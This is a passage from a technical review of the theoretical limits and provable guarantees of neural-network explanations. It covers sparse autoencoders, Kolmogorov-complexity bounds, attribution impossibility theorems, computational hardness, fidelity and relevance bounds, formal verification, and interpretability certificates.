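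With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the network couldn't generalise. A different simplification, which put all the attention on a single token, made the network seem slightly better at generalising than it was. It matched the original well except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model was right slightly more often.

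Simplified versions of models trained to predict the next character of Java code also matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on Java with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest on tasks that need precise copying. When the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

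These were small models, and none of the simplifications was a sparse autoencoder. But the explanation Friedman and colleagues suggest would apply to sparse autoencoders too. A feature may account for little variance on familiar data and still be essential on new data, and a method that keeps only the strongest features will drop it. Ameisen and colleagues found a related failure when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace its refusal to a cause because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

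### Is a partial account still useful?

The malware example also supports the main defence of these methods. Nothing in a simplified model of the kind Friedman and colleagues studied indicates when it stops matching the network, but error nodes show on each prompt that part of the computation is missing. Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to generate hypotheses to test on the original network, which doesn't require a complete graph. If turning down a "chest drain" feature in an X-ray network lowers the pneumothorax score, the feature's direction affects the score, whatever else the dictionary has missed. But this doesn't show that the direction represents only a drain, since it may also contain some of the direction for missing lung markings.

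The defence is much weaker when someone wants to show that a network doesn't use something. If a graph has no drain feature, a hospital can't conclude that the network doesn't use the drain. With a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the traced influence starts at error nodes, and any of those nodes could represent the drain. The drain could also affect the output through attention, which the score doesn't cover.

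The errors are spread unevenly across passages, which makes the size of the remainder less useful to know. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same passages as smaller ones. The passages that the method explains badly at every dictionary size may be the unusual cases that someone most wants to understand.

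## Which errors can no simple explanation avoid?

Better training or a more careful search can reduce many of the errors described so far. Some error would remain even with the best method, because there are far fewer simple explanations than functions a network could compute. Rao develops this idea into a series of theorems, but some are wrong as stated, and the sound ones establish a smaller minimum error than one might expect.

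### Explanations as short programs

Rao measures the simplicity of a function by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. If an explanation g may use at most k bits, the lowest error it can reach is

ε_f(k) = the smallest value (strictly, the infimum) of E(f, g) over all g with K(g) ≤ k

where E is either the average or the worst-case error. This explanation error function never rises as k grows. It reaches zero once k equals K(f), because the network's own shortest program then counts as an explanation.

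The central theorem is that if an explanation's program is shorter than the shortest program that computes the network's function, its output must differ from the network's on at least one input. If the outputs agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute that function, so it could not be shorter than the shortest program that does.

A short program can still be hard to understand. A network that learned a board game purely by playing against itself may have billions of weights, but the training code and its random seed reproduce all of them. That program has zero error and may be short, yet it explains none of the network's moves.

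The guaranteed error can also be tiny. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation gives the wrong label for at least one input. For numerical outputs, Rao's bound on the worst-case error is the smallest possible change to a single output. This bound is 0.001 if the network rounds its probabilities to three decimal places, and zero if outputs can be any real number.

Rao claims that the average error must be above zero too. This fails when the data cover only part of the input space. In the extreme case, every X-ray in the dataset is the same, and an explanation that always gives the network's label for it has an average error of zero. More realistically, nearly all possible images of 299 by 299 pixels look like static, so a simple rule could match the network on every X-ray that anyone will ever take and differ from it only on static. Rao's proof replaces the network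 outside the data with a simple function, then assumes that undoing the replacement takes little extra code, but it could take more code than everything else combined.

### Counting the functions that escape

A counting argument shows that simple explanations must make much larger errors, but only for typical functions. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, and a function can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, so even if each computes a different function, they can exactly match only a tiny share of these functions.

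Allowing some error doesn't help much. An explanation with 10% error can be wrong on up to 102 of the 1,024 combinations, and fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ functions are that close to it. All the explanations together therefore cover fewer than 2⁵⁸¹ functions.

| Error allowed | Functions within reach of one explanation | Share of all functions within reach of any 100-bit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | less than 2⁻⁹²³ |
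| 10% | fewer than 2⁴⁸⁰ | less than 2⁻⁴⁴³ |
| 30% | fewer than 2⁹⁰³ | less than 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million |

Rao's more general version, for random functions of n yes-or-no inputs, is too strong. Rao claims that, with high probability, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers has an error of at least 25%. But a program could store 60% of the table and answer "no" to everything else. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, an error of 20%. The proof's inequality supports the 25% figure only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

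But trained networks aren't random functions. If a random function has 1,024 answers, no network could learn to predict the last 24 from the other 1,000. A network that does well on new patients must therefore have found some regularity. The rule "at least six of the ten findings are present" also has a table of 1,024 answers, but one short sentence describes it. Counting can't show whether a particular network is closer to that rule or to a random table.

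### More inputs, longer explanations

For functions that can't change too quickly, Rao relates the length of an explanation to the number of inputs. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. Let there be d inputs, each between 0 and 1. Dividing the input space into a grid with m cells along each side, and storing one output per cell, gives an explanation with a worst-case error of at most

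L√d / (2m)

because no point in a cell is further than √d/(2m) from its centre. With L = 1 and a permitted error δ of 0.1, two inputs need 8 × 8 = 64 stored values. Ten inputs need 16¹⁰, about a trillion.

This shows only that a grid is a complex explanation, and a simpler one may exist. Rao also claims a lower bound on the error for every Lipschitz function, but a constant function is a counterexample because a short program can describe it exactly.

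A weaker claim does hold, namely that some functions within the slope limit need long explanations. Each cell can have a cone-shaped bump in the middle, pointing up or down. If m is below L/(2δ), the bumps can be taller than δ without exceeding the slope limit. Any two different patterns of bumps then differ by more than 2δ at the tip of some cone, so no explanation can be within δ of both. Each of the 2 to the power mᵈ patterns therefore needs its own explanation, and at least one of those explanations must be mᵈ bits or longer. With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and m = 4, that is 16 bits for two inputs and over a million for ten.

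Some smooth functions therefore have no short explanation, but a trained network may not resemble a field of random bumps. For example, a weighted sum of all 89,401 pixels in a film needs only one coefficient per pixel. Real data also tend to occupy a small part of the input space. Rao shows that, for the average error, the exponent is the dimension of the region that the data fill. If 1,000 measurements always lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. This greatly reduces the number of stored values, but a trillion would still be far too many to read.

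The best error in a neighbourhood is never higher than the best worst-case error over all inputs, so a local explanation should be easier. Rao goes further and claims that, within a ball of radius r, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, but the argument works only if r is at most δ/L. The output then varies so little that "the score is about 0.95" is accurate enough for the whole ball, though it gives no reasons for the score. For larger balls, the proof divides the ball into regions with one constant each and omits the bits needed to store those constants. One can also fit bumps inside a ball, so the exponential growth returns.

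### Does mathematics rule out a right to explanation?

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The argument starts from the premise that people can follow explanations only up to a certain complexity. If a network exceeds that complexity, every explanation people can understand has some error. Rao then says that this error becomes non-negligible as the network grows more complex.

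A network's complexity does not by itself force a simple explanation to have a large error, because the guaranteed minimum error is still only the smallest change to one output. Suppose a network's output is a simple rule plus a complicated term whose size never exceeds 0.001. However complicated that term is, the simple rule is within 0.001 of the network's output on every input.

It is mathematically impossible to comply with a law that demands a short and exact explanation of every possible network on every possible input. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may come close to this, since it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But "sufficient transparency" doesn't require zero error. The practical advice is sounder: a rule should state how much error it tolerates, for what purpose and on which inputs. Regulators would then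 have to test the explanations developers offer, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so none can show in every case that a better explanation doesn't exist.

### One attribution, opposite behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more specific limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the network's output at x minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

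Take a network with one feature, which is 0 for the patient and 1 in the baseline. Completeness forces the attribution to be f(0) − f(1). The table shows five possible networks, with straight lines between the values given:

| f(0) | f(0.2) | f(1) | Attribution | Effect of raising the patient's value slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | score rises |
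| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | score falls |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | score rises |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | score falls |

A feature's attribution, whether zero or positive, does not show what a small change to that feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues prove, for any number of features, that for any attribution and any behaviour near the patient's value, some network has both. They assume that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood and that the networks considered can vary freely there, as ordinary networks of moderate size can.

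So nobody can reliably distinguish between two local behaviours using the attribution alone. Suppose a user wants to know whether a feature affects the score. The sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user answers "yes" for any network where it does, and the specificity is the lowest probability that they answer "no" for any network where it doesn't. The theorem shows that the two add up to at most 1, so the user can't do better than tossing a coin.

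These are worst cases over all the networks allowed, and trained networks might have attributions that are a better guide. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study an average case, the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. However, the rate can fall outside this range, depending on the baseline. For n = 2, it is 31% if the baseline is 0.8 half the time and −0.8 the other half, but only 2% if the baseline is always 0.8.

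Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they don't show how well attributions for whole patches would do.

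An attribution compares a patient's score with a baseline but doesn't predict the effect of changing a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

Users can get around the theorem in several ways. If the network is linear, the attributions show the effect of changing a feature. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature. For larger changes, the user can query the network directly. Suppose its output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect any change of at least 0.01 as the feature rises by up to 0.05. Such a change must affect a stretch of that range at least 0.01 wide, so each random query has at least a one in five chance of finding it, and eleven queries will find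 it more than 90% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries.

### How much one explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how far an explanation narrows down which function the network could be. They start with all the functions that give the same prediction at an input x, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation at x. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

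By this standard, a gradient is uninformative when the network could be any differentiable function, because the value and slope at one point do not constrain the function at any other point. This is compatible with the success of gradients in the work of Bilodeau and colleagues. The gradient correctly describes the function in a small enough neighbourhood of the point, but the size of that neighbourhood is unknown without a limit on how fast the slope changes. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of any depth.

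Some local explanations become informative when more is known about the model. Gradients do if the network has low slopes and curvature, and SHAP does if the tree is shallow. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region instead of at one point. Without such additions, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. They go too far in calling such explanations meaningless, since a correct gradient is a fact about the network. But a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how a change of realistic size would affect it, and the gradient alone isn't guaranteed to show that.

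### Decision trees have no middle ground

Kolmogorov complexity allows any program as an explanation. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, consider only decision trees whose questions come from a fixed collection of simple tests. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions it can ask about one input. One might expect each gain in accuracy to require a somewhat deeper tree. They prove that, for a yes-or-no function and a suitably limited collection of tests, only three cases are possible:

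- On some data distributions, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the function.
- Trees get arbitrarily close on any data, but no limit on their depth follows from the accuracy required.
- Trees of one fixed depth are enough for every data distribution and every level of accuracy short of perfection.

One example is a function that outputs "yes" inside a circle and "no" outside it. If every test in a decision tree compares the same coordinate with a cut-off, no tree can approximate the circle well on all data. If the tests can use any straight line, trees can approximate it, but they need more lines as the data concentrate near the edge. If a narrow band just outside the circle contains no data, a polygon whose edges lie within the band separates the two classes perfectly. Eight lines are enough for a band one-tenth as wide as the circle's radius, and 23 for a band one-hundredth as wide.

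The fixed depth comes from voting. Suppose that, on any data, some tree of depth d is right at least 60% of the time. Then for any finite sample, a fixed number of these trees can be chosen so that their majority vote is right on every point, and they can be combined into a single deeper tree. If no such d exists, some distributions require ever deeper trees, and no fixed depth is enough for a mixture of them.

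A tree of fixed depth may still be impractical. If every input is a yes or a no and each question concerns one input, a tree of depth n can represent any function of n inputs. The favourable case therefore includes all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions in the counting example, although almost none of them has an accurate 100-bit explanation. For a film with 50 patches, the tree could have 2⁵⁰ endpoints. Bressan and colleagues prove that the trees exist but leave open how hard they are to find.

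### The difficulty of finding a small explanation

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study explanations that list a few features that determine the network's answer. They call a set of features δ-relevant if keeping those features fixed and setting all the others to 0 or 1 at random leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least δ.

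The earlier AND network requires both missing lung markings and a visible lung edge. If both are present and δ is 0.9, the smallest relevant set contains both, because keeping only one preserves the answer half the time. For the OR network, either one is enough. SHAP gave the same values for both networks, so relevant sets show a difference that SHAP values don't.

Finding such sets is very hard in general. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a relevant set of at most k features is NP^PP-complete, for any δ from ½ up to but not including 1. The name combines two kinds of problem:

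- NP contains yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, although finding one may take extremely long.
- PP contains problems that ask whether more than half of all possible random choices lead to "yes". The answer must be right even if the majority is a single case.

In an NP^PP problem, checking a proposed solution may require solving PP problems. "Complete" means the problem is in this class and is as hard as any other in it. A film with 50 patches has about 2.1 million sets of five patches, and for each set the other 45 patches have 35 trillion combinations. The proof is about circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, but a neural network can reproduce any such circuit, so the problem is at least as hard for networks.

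Sampling makes it much easier to check a set of features. With 10,000 random combinations, the estimated probability has a standard error of at most 0.005, which matters only if the true probability is very close to δ. Finding a set close to the smallest possible size remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set at most d^(1−α) times the smallest possible size, for any α above zero. With d = 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000.

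These results apply to algorithms that must succeed on every circuit, including circuits built to encode a hard logic puzzle. A trained network may be much easier to explain. An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest possible. Someone could add one patch at a time, stop at eight, and confirm by sampling that those eight preserve the diagnosis 95% of the time. A doctor could use those eight patches even though nobody would know whether five would have been enough.

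## What guarantees can be proved about an explanation's error?

An explanation can come with a proof that its error stays below some limit, even if it isn't the best possible explanation. The weakest proofs limit the average error on inputs like those already tested, and the strongest limit the error on every possible input. Stronger proofs generally need more computation, so researchers have mostly applied them to smaller networks.

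### From tested inputs to new ones

The easiest guarantee to obtain needs only a finished explanation and fresh test inputs. Suppose a surrogate gives the same label as the X-ray network on 3,000 randomly chosen films that were not used to fit it. If the two disagreed on at least one film in 1,000, the chance of seeing no disagreements in the sample would be less than 5%. A hospital can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that they disagree on fewer than 0.1% of films. The test requires running the surrogate and the network 3,000 times each, whatever the network's size. The guarantee applies only to films from the same source, and it doesn't identify the films on which the surrogate differs from the network.

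The argument fails if the test films also helped to fit the explanation. LIME can avoid this by generating new altered inputs. MAPLE, another local method, fits all its linear explanations to one shared set of real data. For each explanation, it gives more weight to the points that a random forest tends to group with the input being explained. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) studies how well explanations fitted this way match the network on unseen data.

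They measure this with mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. The usual score takes the explanation g_x fitted at an input x and tests it on points around x. The mirrored score starts from a real input x, picks a nearby point x′, and tests the explanation fitted at x′ on x:

MNF = E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²], with x drawn from the data and x′ from the neighbourhood of x

This is an error, so lower is better. The comparison always uses a real input, so an explanation isn't penalized for failing to match the network on unrealistic films.

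Their theorem says that, with high probability over the draw of m real inputs,

MNF on new data ≤ MNF on the m inputs + O(ρ · C · ln m)

C is the Rademacher complexity of the functions allowed as local explanations, which measures how well they can fit random labels. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

ρ = ∫ √( (p₁(x′)² + … + p_m(x′)²) / m ) dx′

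where pᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around input i. It equals 1 if all the neighbourhoods are the same and √m if none of them overlap.

Suppose 10,000 films fall into 100 groups of 100. The films in each group share one neighbourhood, and neighbourhoods of different groups don't overlap. Then ρ is √100 = 10, and ρ · C is proportional to 10/√10,000 = 1/√100. The explanations generalise about as well as if each had been fitted to the 100 films in its own group. If no two films' neighbourhoods overlap, each explanation can be fitted to only one film, and the bound is useless however many films there are.

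Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, but a simple function fits them less well. Li and colleagues trained neural networks on several standard regression datasets and found widths at which ρ grew roughly as m^0.2 without a sharp rise in error. At that rate, ignoring the logarithm, halving the extra term takes about ten times as much data. On most of the datasets, the gap between the error on old and new data also shrank as neighbourhoods widened. However, they warn that practical neighbourhoods for images may hardly overlap.

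The theorem requires the network and the neighbourhoods to be chosen using other data. It also covers only the average over many explanations, so the explanation for one patient could be much worse. The O hides a constant, so the theorem mainly shows what the error depends on and doesn't give a hospital a numerical limit.

A second theorem in the same paper bounds the network's own error. If outputs lie between −B and B, then

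test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF on new data + 4 × MNF on training data + O(B · ρ · C · ln m)

where the test and training errors are mean squared differences from the correct answers. A network that did well in training, and that simple explanations match over wide neighbourhoods, should therefore also predict new cases well. This is a reason to prefer networks that are easy to explain, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation gives the right reasons.

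### From fidelity to the reasons for one prediction

A doctor who reads that a diagnosis rests on five findings would expect similar patients with the same five findings to get the same diagnosis. Relevance error measures how far diagnoses depart from this expectation. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for an anchored surrogate, a small fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error.

They describe each input as a list of features with values of +1 or −1, and the network's output lies between −1 and 1. The surrogate is a weighted sum w·z with at most k nonzero coefficients. The two errors are

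fidelity error F = E[¼(w·z − f(z))²]

relevance error R = E[¼(f(z) − f(x))², given that w·z = w·x]

For yes-or-no labels, R is the share of inputs that look the same as x to the surrogate but get a different label from the network. The inputs z come from flipping each feature of x independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ). This is one-half when σ = 0, about 27% when σ = 1 and about 5% when σ = 3. The theorem is

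R ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k · F

The proof has three steps:

1. Let A be the set of inputs z for which w·z = w·x. Anchoring means that w·x = f(x), so the surrogate returns f(x) everywhere in A. R is therefore the surrogate's average error within A.
2. F is the average error over all inputs, and errors are never negative. So F is at least P(A) · R, where P(A) is the probability of drawing an input from A.
3. Any input that keeps the k features used by the surrogate belongs to A. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), so P(A) is at least (1 + e^−σ)^−k. Dividing F by this probability gives the bound.

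For an explanation with two features, a fidelity error of 0.02 and σ = 1, the relevance error is at most 0.037. With five features, the relevance error is at most 32 times the fidelity error at σ = 0, 4.8 times at σ = 1 and 1.3 times at σ = 3. The bound is tightest at σ = 3, but only two or three patches out of 50 then change on average, so the guarantee mostly covers films nearly identical to the original.

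The bound also works in only one direction. An explanation can have a low relevance error and still predict the network's output badly on inputs outside A. Searching for explanations with a low fidelity error may therefore miss some relevant ones.

### What the tests against LIME and MAPLE found

Koriche and colleagues tested two ways of finding anchored explanations on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 100 units for yes-or-no labels and three layers of 150, 100 and 50 units for numerical outputs. These are average results for their exact solver and LIME, with five features and σ = 1. The last column multiplies the solver's fidelity error by 4.8:

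| Dataset | Fidelity error, solver | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, solver | Relevance error, LIME | Proven limit for solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 | 0.51 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 | 1.09 |
| California Housing | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.10 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.10 |

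The measured relevance errors are well below the proven limits. On Nomao the limit is above 1, the highest possible error, so it doesn't constrain the error. Fidelity on Nomao is also poor, since a surrogate that always output 0, halfway between the two labels, would have an error of 0.25.

LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. Results varied a lot between inputs, but such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Koriche and colleagues attribute the difference to LIME's lack of anchoring, which left an average gap at x of 0.026 to 0.783, depending on the dataset.

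But the missing anchor can't be the direct cause of LIME's higher error. As long as w·x isn't zero, multiplying all of LIME's coefficients by f(x)/(w·x) would anchor its explanation without changing which inputs have the same weighted sum as x, so the relevance error would stay the same. LIME must have done worse because it chose less useful features or gave them different relative weights. Anchoring makes the theorem apply, and searching among anchored explanations seems to lead to better features.

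MAPLE matched the network's output at x in only 16% of cases. It does not limit the number of features and used 598 on average on the largest dataset, so the study left it out of the relevance comparison.

For inputs with up to 69 features, the exact solver always proved within two minutes that it had found the lowest fidelity error on its samples. With 149 features or more, it did this for only 2 of 60 inputs. A faster method takes repeated gradient steps, each time keeping the best k coefficients and restoring the anchor. It found explanations almost as good in under 0.15 seconds, even with 1,652 features.

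The theory also requires far more samples than the 5,000 used in these tests. With 100 features, it takes about 2.9 million samples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true fidelity error is at most 0.1 above the measured error. At σ = 1, the multiplier increases that 0.1 to 0.48.

Certifying a finished explanation takes less computation if its coefficients can't offset one another. One can then hold its five features fixed, vary the others 5,000 times and measure the relevance error directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true error is at most 0.017 above the measured one, with 95% confidence. An explanation with a measured error of 0.007 would have a certified limit of 0.024 instead of 0.51. The theorem is more useful during the search, when measuring relevance for every candidate would be slow.

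Both guarantees apply to the artificial neighbourhood, which may contain few realistic inputs. In these tests, each number was represented by four yes-or-no features, one for each quarter of the data. Flipping these features independently can put a house in two income quarters or in none. California Housing has eight such numbers. At σ = 1, fewer than one sampled house in 1,000 falls in exactly one quarter for every number, so the certified error describes the network's behaviour almost entirely on impossible houses.

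### When the explanation comes from a surrogate

Sometimes a surrogate is too complicated to read, and researchers explain the surrogate instead of the network. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) does this for graph neural networks, which classify items by using the items they are linked to. The method trains a simpler, mostly linear graph model to imitate the network, then uses that model to score how much each linked item matters.

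They call an explanation faithful if weighting the items by these scores hardly changes the network's prediction, both on the original graph and on slightly altered versions. If the surrogate is always within α of the network, then

change in the network's prediction ≤ change in the surrogate's prediction + 2α

The bound includes α twice because the surrogate's prediction can differ from the network's by up to α both before and after the weighting. If the weighting changes the surrogate's prediction by 0.02 and α is 0.05, the network's prediction changes by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12.

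This requires the surrogate to be accurate on the weighted and altered graphs as well as on the original. Pereira and colleagues train it only on the original graph, so a low training error doesn't establish α. They tested the method on eight standard node-classification tasks.

### Features that fix the answer

A verified explanation is a set of features whose values determine the network's label, whatever values the other features take. Its relevance error is zero, which is proved for every possible input instead of estimated from samples. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) proves this with a verifier, a program that searches for an input meeting given conditions. To test a set of features, the user has the verifier search for an input that keeps those features' values but gets a different label. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the set is a valid explanation.

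Suppose a network reports pneumothorax if a film shows both missing lung markings and a visible lung edge, or if it shows a chest drain. On a film with all three, a simple search starts with the full set and tries to remove one finding at a time:

1. It asks whether the label could change if the drain were free to vary. It couldn't, because the other two findings are enough, so the search removes the drain.
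2. It asks the same about the lung markings. Without the markings or the drain, the label could change, so the markings stay.
3. The lung edge stays for the same reason.

The result is a minimal explanation, since neither remaining finding can be removed. But it isn't the smallest one, because the drain alone also fixes the label. The search would have found this smaller explanation if it had tried to remove the markings first. Bassan and Katz therefore use a quick approximate method to rank the features and try to remove the least important first.

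Finding the smallest set of features that explains a prediction is very hard, but it is possible to prove how much larger than the smallest a given explanation might be. If changing one feature alone can change the label, every valid explanation must include that feature. If changing two features together can change the label, every valid explanation must include at least one of them. These facts give a lower bound on the size of any explanation. If the bound is five, for example, an explanation with seven features is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest.

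In the X-ray example, changing the drain together with either the markings or the edge can change the label. The drain alone covers both pairs, so the lower bound is one finding. The explanation with two findings is therefore at most twice as large as necessary, and in this case it is exactly twice as large.

The search needs one query for each feature, or 89,401 for a film of 299 by 299 pixels. Each query is an NP-complete problem, and queries become slower as more pixels are free to vary. Bassan and Katz reduce the number of queries by treating groups of related pixels as units, so a film divided into 50 patches needs 50 queries. They tested their methods on networks that classify images of digits and clothing, which are much simpler tasks than diagnosing a chest X-ray, and report that the methods often ran 40% faster than existing tools.

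The explanations can be long because the guarantee allows no exceptions. If altering a single pixel in any of 40 patches could change the label, all 40 patches have to be in the explanation, even if no real film would contain such a pixel. In an illustrative loan example from Koriche and colleagues, guaranteeing approval takes six conditions, but two are enough if 2% of the applicants who meet them may get a different decision. Limiting how far the free pixels may change can also shorten the explanation, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

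### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

A correct account of how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each had a single attention layer and was trained to find the largest number in a short list.

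With 64 possible numbers and four numbers in each list, there are about 16.8 million lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher finds that the attention step gives more weight to larger numbers and that the next step copies the number with the most weight. For a shorter proof, the researcher could check the attention step on all 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers and the copying step on all 64 numbers, then assume the worst case for everything else the network does.

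That assumption makes the bound looser. Suppose the main mechanism puts the right answer 3 points ahead, and three leftover terms can each reduce the lead by up to 1.2. Together they could remove 3.6 points, so the proof doesn't establish that the answer is correct. The network may still be right on every such list, because the three terms may never reach their worst values together. A longer proof that checks the combinations could recover some of the accuracy lost from the bound.

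Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to tighter bounds. Their main obstacle was leftover error like that in the example, which has no obvious structure and adds up from one part of the network to the next.

The bound covers every possible list. Because the proof uses the network's actual weights, the bound holds even if the researcher has misunderstood the network, though a wrong account makes it weaker. A tight bound is therefore evidence for the account, but a weak one may only mean that the leftover terms were hard to control.

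### Matching the network under interventions

Approximate causal abstraction compares an explanation with the network while someone changes the network's internal values. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) developed the idea in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*. It needs a map τ from the network's internal state to the variables in the explanation. In its worst-case form, the explanation has an error of at most α if

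d(τ(network after the change), explanation after the matching change) ≤ α

for every change in a chosen set, where d is a distance between states.

For instance, one explanation of the X-ray network might be that it has one unit for missing lung markings and one for a chest drain, and reports pneumothorax if either is active. A researcher can run the network on a healthy film and replace the drain unit's value with its value from a film that shows a drain. Under this explanation, the label should change to pneumothorax. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong about the mechanism, even if it gives the right label for every ordinary film.

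This makes the guarantee stronger than one about fidelity, but it covers only the chosen changes. Testing them all takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 films there are nearly 100 million ways to copy one unit's value from one film to another, so in practice researchers test a sample. The result is then a statistical estimate, not a proof about every change. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues used such tests on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, but only for one simple number-comparison task.

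### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

One sparse-autoencoder score described earlier uses a language model's loss when a reconstruction replaces its activations. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace one layer's activations this way and use the resulting loss, in bits per token, to bound the original model's loss on new text.

Their method assumes that the model and the autoencoder are fixed, and that the test passages are independent random samples. It also needs a limit on the loss, so they mix the model's probabilities equally with a uniform guess over all tokens. A separate set of text determines a pool of features that the reconstruction may use. With high probability,

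model's loss on new text ≤ L + ε + Δη + sampling terms

L is the loss measured when the reconstruction uses only features from the pool. ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full reconstruction. η is the share of passages that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the range of possible losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of test passages.

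Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. They obtained one for each of three models:

| Model | Test passages | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction | Certified limit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
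| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

The certificate bounds the model's loss indirectly, through the autoencoder, because a low limit is supposed to show that the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions. It isn't meant to be the best bound on that loss. Testing the original Llama model directly on the same number of passages gives a limit of 5.59 bits.

But beating uniform guessing is an easy test. When the reconstruction increases the loss on every passage, L is the original loss plus ε. The certificate adds ε again, giving the original loss plus 2ε. For Llama, this sum stays below the loss from uniform guessing until ε reaches about 5.8 bits. At that point, the correct token's probability, after mixing with the uniform guess, has fallen on average to about one fifty-seventh of its original value.

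The choice of layer made a large difference for Llama. The lowest possible limit in this table is what the certificate would approach with unlimited test text:

| Layer | Gap ε | Lowest possible limit | Same most likely token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 47% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

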